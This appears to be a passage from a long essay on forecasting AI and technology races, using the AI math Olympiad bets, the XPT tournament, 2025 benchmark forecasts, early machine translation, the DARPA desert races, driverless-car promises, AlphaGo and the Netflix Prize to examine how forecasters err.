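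Christiano took into account that there would be several chances to succeed, but he meant several contests rather than several teams. In the discussion under his post, he noted that problems vary in how well they suit a computer, so one of four contests might well be easy enough. He called his forecast an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also thought the outcome would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, because investment in automated theorem proving had been low.

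A former IMO silver medalist replied that computers could probably already solve most of the geometry problems. A program built for the contest might therefore win gold without solving the hardest problem. Another commenter gave a 30% chance of gold and, when asked why, cited only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought.

The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to a larger group in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar describes the design in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Over four months, they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive explanations. They made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before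 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the eventual result a 2.3% probability and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were much more optimistic.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Early 2022 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | At least 16% |
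| Manifold traders | Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% |
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% |
| Experts on the subject | October 2022 | 8.6% |
| Manifold traders | May 2025 | 82% |
| Manifold traders | July 12, 2025 | 45% |

The early market price is weak evidence of what traders believed. One person moved it from 58% to 40% and called the bet a steal, but complained that it would lock up the money for years. A trader who can earn more elsewhere has little reason to correct a price in a market that won't pay out for a long time.

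The last two prices come from saved copies of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market price fell by almost half just before the event, for unclear reasons. In May, traders had already noted that AI systems were poor at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. One trader dismissed OpenAI's public model o3 as hopeless at Olympiad problems and expected any success to come from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written shortly before the contest, observed that no system had yet reached a gold-medal score.

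### Gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 out of 42, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In its announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI called its system an experimental research model and said it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Traders who judged OpenAI by its public models were therefore judging the wrong system. The market rose to 93% after the announcement and later resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

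By the next contest, in July 2026, several developers had passed that standard.

| Contest | Developer | Score | Standing of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 | Announced by the company, unofficial medal |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 | Announced by the company, unofficial medal |
| 2026 | Huawei | 42 | Reportedly graded by the IMO's organizers |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu | 42 | Reportedly graded by the IMO's organizers |
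| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | An investor's private test |

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls the 2025 medals unofficial. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu, which owns the social media app RedNote, submitted its 2026 solutions to the organizers for grading. The companies had a time limit and received the problems only after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited any human help during the test. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

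The private test is weaker evidence. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models himself. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers, and one of the four models came from Anthropic. The organizers graded Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's solutions, according to the same article. One official result is enough to answer whether any system can get full marks, but the answer to how many developers can do so would depend heavily on whether Das's test counts.

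### How much one surprise proves

Christiano proposed learning from the bet by multiplying the weight given to each forecaster by the probability that forecaster had assigned to what happened. A gold medal therefore doubles Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. If no AI system had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about 10%, because he gave that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Christiano later added that updating less would also be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

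The same rule raises the weight of the Institute's experts relative to its superforecasters by a factor of 3.7. The superforecasters also did worse than the experts on three other AI questions in the tournament, about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6%.

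If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But faster progress in language models could have caused all four, so the surprises count as much less than four separate failures. Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including those on energy, weapons and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate.

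The habit of expecting little change, which helps elsewhere, may have hurt the superforecasters here. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Sempere warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people who practice on short-term questions may learn to expect little change. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 0% will usually have a better record than one who says 2%, until the disaster happens.

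### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

A later group of forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people, around the start of 2025, to predict the best scores at the end of that year. Most participants who worked in AI or studied it had five years of experience or less, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

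| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Some people answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so part of the predicted progress had already happened.

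The forecasters were too optimistic about scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that scores would rise quickly because many laboratories were trying to do well on this test. That argument may still have been sound, because flaws in the test could explain much of the shortfall. OpenAI later audited the test and found enough faulty problems that a perfect system might score only about 84%.

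On Cybench, some participants expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, since a good result might suggest that a model was dangerous. This is a weak reason to forecast a low score for the field as a whole. If each of five laboratories independently has a 70% chance of withholding a high score, there is an 83% chance that at least one will publish. Participants' forecasts were too low, and so was that of Pimpale and colleagues, who extrapolated a trend to 66% for the best agent in January 2026.

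### Any system or a named company?

Two questions about the same capability can have very different answers if one includes an extra condition. The contest that Christiano and Yudkowsky first discussed, the IMO Grand Challenge, required developers to publish their system's code before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky objected that this could make the answer no even if the technology existed, so his 16% forecast covered only the capability. OpenAI's unreleased model would have failed the original code requirement.

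Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected such conditions to matter. A saved copy of Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) from July 2025 gives median dates for gold of January 2026 by a publicly available language model and June 2026 by an open-source system. For the main prize in a separate AI mathematics competition, forecasters gave 17% for 2025, 32% for 2026, 24% for 2027 and 36% for 2028 or later. These add up to about 109%, although the prize can be won for the first time in only one year, so even a large crowd's forecasts can contradict each other when it answers each part separately.

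Sempere notes that a list of leading laboratories in a forecasting question may leave out important Chinese companies or an unexpected newcomer. He and his colleagues instead counted any laboratory that had recently trained a model using at least 1% of the computing power used for the largest one so far. Xiaohongshu first entered the Olympiad in 2026, so someone who asked in 2025 whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be first to get an officially graded perfect score could have received an accurate answer of no and still been unprepared for the capability.

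A company named in a forecasting question can also change the terms used to resolve it. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025, so nobody could resolve the question, although other companies' models could still become more persuasive.

Asking for a date rather than a probability can also change the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to give high or low values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing, so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the truth was below a high value or above a low one. A second group saw those values and estimated the odds. Their median answer was 3 to 1, but it would have been 9 to 1 if the two methods agreed. The first group's ranges were too narrow, and the second group's odds were too cautious.

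The Institute asked forecasters in its tournament for the year in which AI would win gold, so the low probabilities for 2025 may partly reflect ranges that were too narrow. A forecaster can check for this by estimating both the year of a win and the probability of a win by a given year, then explaining any difference between the two answers.

### Averaging forecasts that share evidence

Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. In the Institute's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, because some individual errors cancelled out. But the median didn't beat simple trend extrapolation, and it kept errors that most participants made, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly.

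For an average of n equally good forecasts whose errors have correlation r, the number of independent forecasts that would be equally accurate is

n / (1 + (n - 1)r).

| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 forecasts | Value of 80 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, eighty forecasters provide about as much information as three independent ones, and adding more people would hardly help. A panel gains more from someone with different information, such as an engineer who knows why a project failed, than from another person who has read the same announcements.

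Shared evidence also makes a panel look more certain than it should. Tversky and Kahneman noted that predictions are more accurate when they draw on independent sources, but people feel more confident when their sources are redundant, because redundant sources agree. Discussion can have a similar effect. Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the nine AI experts grew by 35%. We can't tell from the smaller spread alone whether the superforecasters learned from one another's arguments or moved toward the group without good reason.

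Averaging forecasts can also understate the combined evidence. Suppose three analysts each start with a 10% forecast that some team will succeed this year. Each then reads a report that is three times as likely to exist if a team will succeed as if none will, and raises the forecast to 25%. If they all read the same report, the average of 25% is correct. But if each read a different report, and the reports are independent given the outcome, the combined evidence raises the chance to 75%. A panel therefore needs to collect its members' reasons as well as their forecasts.

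Averaging forecasts makes sense only if everyone is answering the same question. If each analyst covers a different laboratory, the average is a typical laboratory's chance of success, which can be far below the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds.

### Too few teams or too slow a pace?

The Olympiad forecasts could have been too low because forecasters considered only one leading team. If so, we can calculate what they should have forecast by treating their answer as a single team's chance of success and adding independent teams with the same chance.

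| Number of teams | If one team has a 2.3% chance | If one team has an 8.6% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 7% | 24% |
| 10 | 21% | 59% |
| 30 | 50% | 93% |

Forgetting a few rival teams could explain part of the experts' error, but the superforecasters would have had to forget 29 teams to turn an even chance into 2.3%. Both groups were also asked about AI in general, and there is no record that they had a single team in mind.

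That two teams reached the same score in the same contest also suggests that teams in general were progressing faster than the experts expected. If five teams had succeeded or failed independently, with the experts' 8.6% chance that at least one would succeed, the chance of a second success given a first would have been only about 4%. So by July 2025, either each team's chance was much higher than the experts had thought, or the teams' successes had a strong shared cause.

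The best evidence comes from a question that named the teams, so forecasters could not have overlooked a competitor. The AI Digest survey asked participants to forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that the survey's starting figure was out of date, but concluded that this explained only part of the error. Revenue had grown about 4.8-fold in a year, whereas many participants had expected it to double or triple.

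Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress, as with driverless cars. In the Institute's tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Neglecting the number of teams should lead forecasters to underestimate progress, so it can't explain these errors.

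But the two explanations overlap, because new teams entering a field can speed it up. Theorem proving had attracted little investment when Christiano made his forecast, but OpenAI then reached gold with a language model, so the relevant companies included some that were building more general systems.

A panel could separate the two errors by asking half its members for the chance that each named laboratory will succeed and the other half for the chance that any will. Suppose the first half gives each of five laboratories an 8% chance and the second half gives the whole field 10%. If the laboratories were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 34%, so the panel's answers imply that the five are equivalent to only 1.3 independent laboratories. The members would then have to explain why the laboratories are so likely to fail together, or raise the forecast for the field.

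## In which races did every team fall short of the forecast?

In several races, forecasters expected success years before any team achieved it, although most underestimated AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. A linguist promised computer translation by the late 1950s, the manager of a desert race for robots predicted a winner in 2004, and car companies promised driverless cars by about 2020. In each case, the teams may have met the same obstacle or failed for separate reasons. The difference matters for the next forecast because an obstacle lowers every team's chances only if they all face it.

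### Machine translation from 1954 to 1966

The goal was a computer program that could translate Russian scientific articles into usable English without a human editor. On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a first program in New York that translated more than 60 sentences.

Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the program had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings and only six rules. The rules set the word order and chose between two possible translations by checking codes attached to neighboring entries. For example, the program used the ending after the stem "ugl-" to decide whether it meant "angle" or "coal".

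Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", computers might well be translating several languages in important fields. According to *Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, he thought translating scientific and technical writing might take as many as a hundred rules. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a machine designed especially for translation within three to five years, according to a press report reproduced by Hutchins (1994).

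Other research groups didn't share this optimism. Hutchins writes that they dismissed the demonstration and were years away from showing any results of their own. The failed forecast was therefore the view of the most visible team and its corporate partner, not the consensus of the field.

Machine translation grew into a large field. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a committee that advised the U.S. agencies funding the research, lists 13 universities, companies and other institutions supported by the National Science Foundation. The foundation, the armed forces and the Central Intelligence Agency together spent about $19.8 million.

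Georgetown received its first government grant in 1956. Its researchers examined the 1954 coding system for a few months, then abandoned it. Dostert let four groups with different methods compete. In 1962, people still had to correct the output, and a corrected translation took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human one. ALPAC concluded in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect".

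ALPAC cited a reading test in which readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations. In another experiment, 23 translators corrected machine output. Eight found this harder than translating from scratch, six about the same, and nine easier.

### Four translations of one article

ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of passages from a Russian article on space biology. One passage lists plants, including *luk*, a word that means both "onion" and "bow". Two systems printed "onion/bow", and the other two left the word in Russian. The trick that separated "angle" from "coal" in 1954 wouldn't have helped, because *luk* takes the same endings in both meanings. A program has to use the surrounding plant names to choose "onion".

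Some other faults were specific to one system and easy to repair. One program translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", but two others had the correct term in their dictionaries. Choosing a meaning from the context was harder. The U.S. Air Force's system translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and the system from Bunker-Ramo, an electronics company, gave "tissues/cloth".

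Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 1964 that machine translation had reached a "semantic barrier", because a program would have to understand a text to translate it well. He told ALPAC's chairman that he was convinced fully automatic translation would come one day, but that researchers lacked basic knowledge and nobody could tell when they would acquire it.

The four systems were less independent than they seem. One was essentially Georgetown's. Paul Garvin, the linguist who had worked out the 1954 rules, had moved to Bunker-Ramo. He told the committee that he wouldn't advise the company to start a translation service. Ideas carried over from Georgetown could explain some of the faults the systems shared. Even so, the evidence for a shared obstacle is strong, because teams with different methods made the same kind of error, and a leading researcher could name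 the missing knowledge but didn't know how to get it.

The years after 1966 provide much less evidence about how hard the problem was, because the ALPAC report ended substantial U.S. funding for some twenty years (Hutchins, *ALPAC*, 1996). Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. A forecaster who counts each of those twenty years as a full year of failed attempts will be too pessimistic. ALPAC had thought a sudden success very unlikely, and its advice helped make that forecast come true. Good automatic translation eventually came from programs that learn from large collections of text instead of following rules written by linguists.

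### A desert race without a finisher

In 2004, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the U.S. military, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert in less than ten hours. Teams got the route, a list of map coordinates, only a few hours before the start. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists 106 applications. DARPA invited 25 teams to a qualifying event; 21 came, and 15 qualified.

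Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004) reports that race manager Jose Negron predicted a team would finish in time, while course designer Sal Fish found that hard to believe. Many insiders thought only Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team had a realistic chance.

Two teams withdrew before the start, and none of the other 13 got farther than 7.4 miles. Four vehicles failed in or near the starting area. One of them hit a wall and another circled the wrong way.

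| Vehicle | Distance | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team | 7.4 miles | Left the road on a mountain bend and got caught on a bank |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 miles | Got stuck in an embankment |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 miles | Got stuck on a rock the size of a football |
| Golem Group | 5.2 miles | Didn't apply enough throttle to climb a hill |
| Team Caltech | 1.3 miles | Drove through a fence and couldn't get back |
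| TerraMax | 1.2 miles | Kept backing away from bushes |
| SciAutonics I | 0.75 miles | Left the route and couldn't find it again |
| Team CIMAR | 0.45 miles | Got tangled in wire |
| Team ENSCO | 0.2 miles | Flipped over at its first sharp turn |

Tom Strat, DARPA's deputy program manager, saw a pattern in these failures. Some vehicles followed the route accurately but couldn't sense obstacles, while others sensed obstacles well but strayed from the route or reacted to obstacles that weren't there. Few teams had combined the two abilities in one reliable vehicle.

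Lack of preparation probably explains much of this. DARPA had opened the competition only 13 months earlier, and many entrants had never worked on such vehicles. In February 2004, when the Red Team was already making long test runs, most of its rivals hadn't finished connecting their electronics. On the first day of qualifying, only two of the eight vehicles that tried got out of the gate.

The Red Team was the best prepared, but its vehicle rolled over in a test ten days before the race and never again avoided obstacles as reliably. On the morning of the race, the team's software predicted a time of 13 hours. To get below ten hours, the team raised the planned speeds and reduced the safety margins.

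### Five finishers nineteen months later

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on October 8, 2005. The table compares the two races, with the later figures from DARPA (2006).

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Applications | 106 | 195 |
| Vehicles that started | 13 | 23 |
| Median distance | 0.75 miles | 26 miles |
| Longest distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
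| Finishers | 0 | 5, four of them within ten hours |

The 2006 report gives 15 starters for the first race, because it includes the two teams that withdrew.

Stanford University won the 2005 DARPA race in just under seven hours. The next three vehicles finished within 37 minutes of it, according to the times in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (2005). TerraMax, a truck that bushes had stopped in 2004, completed the course on the second day. Eleven of the twelve organizations whose vehicles had started in 2004 raced again, and all eleven got farther than before, including ENSCO, which went 81 miles after managing only 0.2 in 2004.

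The distances somewhat exaggerate the improvement. In 2004, the vehicles reached a steep ridge with tight bends after only about four miles, and some teams complained about its position. The 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and left its hardest mountain pass for the end. The Red Team's 2004 vehicle might have gone well beyond its 7.4 miles on the 2005 course.

Teams changed their preparation more than their vehicles. DARPA judged that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing, so the contest was largely about software. Stanford's team started with an ordinary Volkswagen and had a separate group do the testing. The team formed in July 2004 and had a simple version of the whole system driving by December. The car then covered many hundreds of miles on its own. Its software used machine learning, and DARPA credited programs that learned to recognize passable ground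 from repeated experience.

DARPA also changed how it selected teams. In 2004, it relied mainly on technical papers to choose teams for the qualifying event. For the second race, it asked for videos of working vehicles and then visited 118 teams to watch each vehicle make three runs on a standard course. The better selection probably explains part of the rise in the median distance, but it can't explain why some vehicles finished. DARPA published the teams' technical papers both times, and R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* quotes an official who saw many teams help each other at the qualifying event. The teams in the second race were therefore more coordinated than competing companies that guard their methods.

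### What a total failure can teach

Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the first race. Within weeks, William Whittaker, who led the Red Team, correctly predicted in writing that a vehicle would complete the challenge in September or October 2005. Some veteran roboticists expected the challenge to remain unbeaten for years, according to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder*.

The usual ways of learning from failure give forecasts that differ just as widely. In the earlier example of ten teams, the goal had a 50% chance of being out of reach, and otherwise each team had a 40% chance of reaching it. If we apply those numbers to the 13 failures of 2004, the chance that any vehicle finishes in 2005 is about 1 in 770. Laplace's rule, counting each vehicle as one trial, gives a 62% chance of at least one finisher among 23 starters but an 8% chance of five or more.

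Both calculations assume that the 2005 vehicles had the same chance of finishing as the 2004 ones. The 13 failures were good evidence of what teams could do after a year of hurried work, but little evidence of what the same teams could do after 19 more months. The failures also made later success more likely, because they showed engineers what to fix and attracted new entrants. In the three weeks after the first race, more than 200 people wrote to DARPA about a second one.

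Well before October 2005, a forecaster could have relied on newer evidence instead of the earlier failures. DARPA found that teams whose videos scored high tended to do well in the race, and that results from the May site visits also predicted performance. At the qualifying event, 23 of 43 vehicles completed a 2.5-mile course at least once, compared with 8 of 21 on a 1.4-mile course in 2004.

After the desert race, engineers could explain most of the breakdowns and knew how to start repairing them. In 1966, by contrast, researchers had already tried several methods of machine translation for years, and Yngve couldn't say how to get past the barrier. When every team fails, forecasters should therefore ask the teams what they would do differently next time and whether they have already begun.

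### Driverless cars promised by 2021

Several people from the desert races went on to develop driverless cars for public roads. Chris Urmson, the Red Team's technical director, later led Google's project, which became the company Waymo. The goal grew from completing a single desert course to carrying passengers through traffic with nobody ready to take over the driving.

| Company and date of promise | What it promised | Service at the promised date | What happened later |
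|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, July 2016 | Fully automated cars in series production by 2021 | Driver assistance only | From 2024, an option in Germany that drives in slow motorway traffic |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Test rides in Miami with safety drivers | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
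| Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars for most of its rides within five years | Self-driving cars for very few rides, with safety drivers | Lyft sold its own self-driving unit in 2021 and now relies on partners |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | None | Its subsidiary Cruise sold driverless rides from 2022, and GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
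| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for its driverless service in the first two years of production, from 2020 | Fewer than 1,000 cars | About 2,500 cars in five U.S. metropolitan areas in November 2025 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None, and drivers had to supervise the software | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat |

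All six companies fell far short, but a modest enough forecast for the whole field could still have been right. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. A 2016 forecast that at least one company would do this in at least one city by 2021 would have been correct, but a forecast that driverless cars would be common in most large cities would have been wrong.

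One obstacle affected every company. Cars have to handle situations so rare that engineers may not meet them in years of testing, and a mistake can kill someone. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving it would take to prove that a car was safe enough. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive

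ln 20 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Companies can get earlier evidence from simulations and minor crashes, and they have launched services without such a proof. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025.

The companies left the race for more varied reasons. Cruise lost its permit to drive without safety drivers in California in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. It had already been selling driverless rides for over a year, so a purely technical barrier can't explain why it left. GM stopped funding Cruise, citing the time and money that expansion would take and an increasingly competitive market. When Argo AI closed, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable driverless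 cars at scale were still a long way off. Uber suspended its tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020.

A shared obstacle explains the missed dates better than it explains the closures. The six self-driving companies all fell behind despite using different sensors and business plans, which is hard to attribute to unrelated mistakes. But Waymo kept expanding while others gave up, and Baidu has run driverless taxis in China since 2022, so the obstacle didn't make a limited service impossible.

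### Promises as marketing

Defenders of the forecasters could object that many of these dates were marketing. Companies announce early dates to attract investors, staff and partners, so a missed date doesn't show that the company's engineers misjudged the problem.

There is good evidence for this view. Hutchins thinks Dostert's most important aim in 1954 was probably to attract research money, which the demonstration did. In March 2021, a Tesla engineer told California regulators that a public claim by Elon Musk about full self-driving didn't match "engineering reality", according to the regulators' memo of the call. Negron also had a race to publicize, and DARPA had prepared a 6,500-seat arena near the finish line.

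Some companies invested heavily in self-driving cars, so marketing doesn't fully explain their forecasts. GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise, and Ford pledged $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017. These investments suggest that their managers expected a large business, although they don't prove that the managers expected it by the announced year.

Even if every company gave an honest date, a reader who noticed only the earliest would be misled. Suppose five companies each publish their best estimate of when driverless taxis will arrive, and their errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of three years. The earliest of the five dates will be about 3.5 years too early on average. Companies also read one another's announcements, and a company that names a later date than its rivals may look behind, so a reader may learn little more from five matching promises than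 from one.

A promise is still evidence that a team is trying, and it still describes the team's goal. To estimate the date, it is safer to look at steps a company wouldn't take unless it was nearly ready, such as removing safety drivers from cars that carry paying passengers. The company's earlier promises also help. If it missed its last three dates by two years each, it will probably miss the next one by a similar amount.

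### Three cases chosen for their outcome

A search for races in which every team fell short will find some whether such races are common or rare, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a whole field misses its forecast. The table of driverless cars has the same problem, since its six companies are famous partly because they failed. If each company had an independent 50% chance of keeping its promise, all six would miss only once in 64 times, but that calculation is valid only for companies picked before anyone knew the results.

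Companies sometimes came closer to keeping less famous promises. In 2017, Honda announced that it aimed to start selling cars in 2020 that could drive themselves on highways. In March 2021, it began leasing a hundred cars that could do so in traffic jams. Honda had promised less than Ford or Tesla and was only a few months late, although its cars could do less than it had suggested.

To estimate how often every team falls short of a forecast, a researcher would have to record forecasts when people make them and track all of them until they resolve. The tournament that included the Olympiad question did this for 38 resolved questions, so it is better evidence about frequency than a list of well-known failures, however long.

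The cases do support the weaker claim that many teams and a lot of money can't guarantee success by a given date. They also suggest why the delays differed. Translation needed knowledge that nobody had, and it took decades. The desert race mostly needed testing and better software, and took 19 months. Driverless taxis needed years of experience with rare events before even a limited service could open. But with only one case of each kind, the pattern could be a coincidence, and it is easy to name the obstacle once we know how long it lasted. Forecasters could test the idea by writing down, before any team succeeds, what is blocking each current race and how long they expect it to last.

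## In which races did success come suddenly, and how soon did others follow?

Teams have also reached some AI goals years earlier than researchers expected, and rivals often followed within months. The follow-on lag is the time between the first team's success and the next team's, when only the first team has the capability. The length of this lag is a clue to why the first success came when it did.

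If teams progress steadily and independently, a second success shouldn't follow quickly. In the earlier example, ten teams each had a hazard rate of 5% a year. Once one succeeds, the other nine have a combined rate of 45% a year. The median wait for the next success is then 1.5 years, and the chance that it comes within four months is 14%. If something raises each team's rate to 100% a year, the median wait falls to four weeks and the chance rises to 95%.

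A shared cause, such as faster chips or a newly published method, can speed up every team before any of them succeeds. The first success can also speed up the other teams by showing them that the goal is possible and how to reach it. Both shorten the lag between the first success and the next, so a forecaster can't tell from its length alone which one shortened it. Without the leader, a second team would have succeeded at about the same time if there was a shared cause, but the whole field would have taken longer if the rivals needed an example to follow.

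The best evidence of whether a team learned from the first success is what it was doing before it heard of it. A team that copies the winner's published settings has clearly learned from it. A team that was already close, or that succeeds sooner than anyone could build such a system from scratch, has learned little from the winner. The academics who published public-key cryptography, for instance, had no example to follow because GCHQ had kept its methods secret.

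### Computer Go

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, and it has far more possible positions than chess. In May 2014, Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a computer would beat a top professional on equal terms. He said maybe ten years, though he didn't like making predictions. Crazy Stone had recently beaten a professional, but only after starting with four extra stones.

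Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5-0 in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4-1. DeepMind's paper in Nature compared AlphaGo with the best programs available at the time.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many computers | 3140 |
| Fan Hui | 2908 |
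| AlphaGo on one computer | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| Zen | 1888 |
| Pachi | 1298 |
| Fuego | 1148 |

Running on one computer, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Its rating was about 960 points above Crazy Stone's, which implies a 99.6% chance of beating it in a given game. A forecaster who tracked only public programs would have seen nothing close to professional strength until the announcement.

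Coulom's answer was not as bad as it looks. If ten years was his median and he assumed a constant hazard rate, his answer implied a 12% chance of success within the 22 months it took.

Several teams had access to the decisive method. In December 2014, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh and a group that included DeepMind staff separately published neural networks that predicted expert players' moves. Facebook combined a similar network with a search program and came third in an online tournament for Go programs in January 2016. DeepMind announced AlphaGo that month, so Facebook had started without its example.

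Other programs reached professional strength only after DeepMind had published its method. Zen's developers added neural networks, and in November 2016 the new version won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a former champion. That was 13 months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui and ten months after the Nature paper. In March 2017, a program from the Chinese company Tencent beat the new Zen in the final of a computer tournament. A shared method had probably made it possible for several teams to reach strong amateur play, but reaching professional strength seems to have depended more on DeepMind's example.

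### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. The contest measured the typical error by squaring each prediction's error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives a starting error of 0.9525 and a target of 0.8572.

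| Date | Best improvement | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 8.43% | 8.43 points |
| October 2008 | 9.44% | 1.01 points |
| July 2009 | 10.06% | 0.62 points |

The slowdown made it hard to predict when a team would succeed. In October 2007, the leaders needed another 1.57 points, which would have taken ten weeks at the first year's pace but took almost 21 months. A year later, a forecaster who assumed the second year's pace would continue would have predicted success in late April 2009, only two months too early. But the second year's gain was only 12% of the first year's, and if gains had kept shrinking at that rate, nobody would have passed 9.6%.

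Teams kept improving by combining their predictions. BellKor, the first year's winner, blended 107 separate sets of predictions, according to *Netflix* (2007), a blog post about the result. BellKor then joined a rival, BigChaos, and together they won the second year's prize. A third team joined them to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which first passed 10% on June 26, 2009, according to *Netflix Prize contest dramatic finish* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2009).

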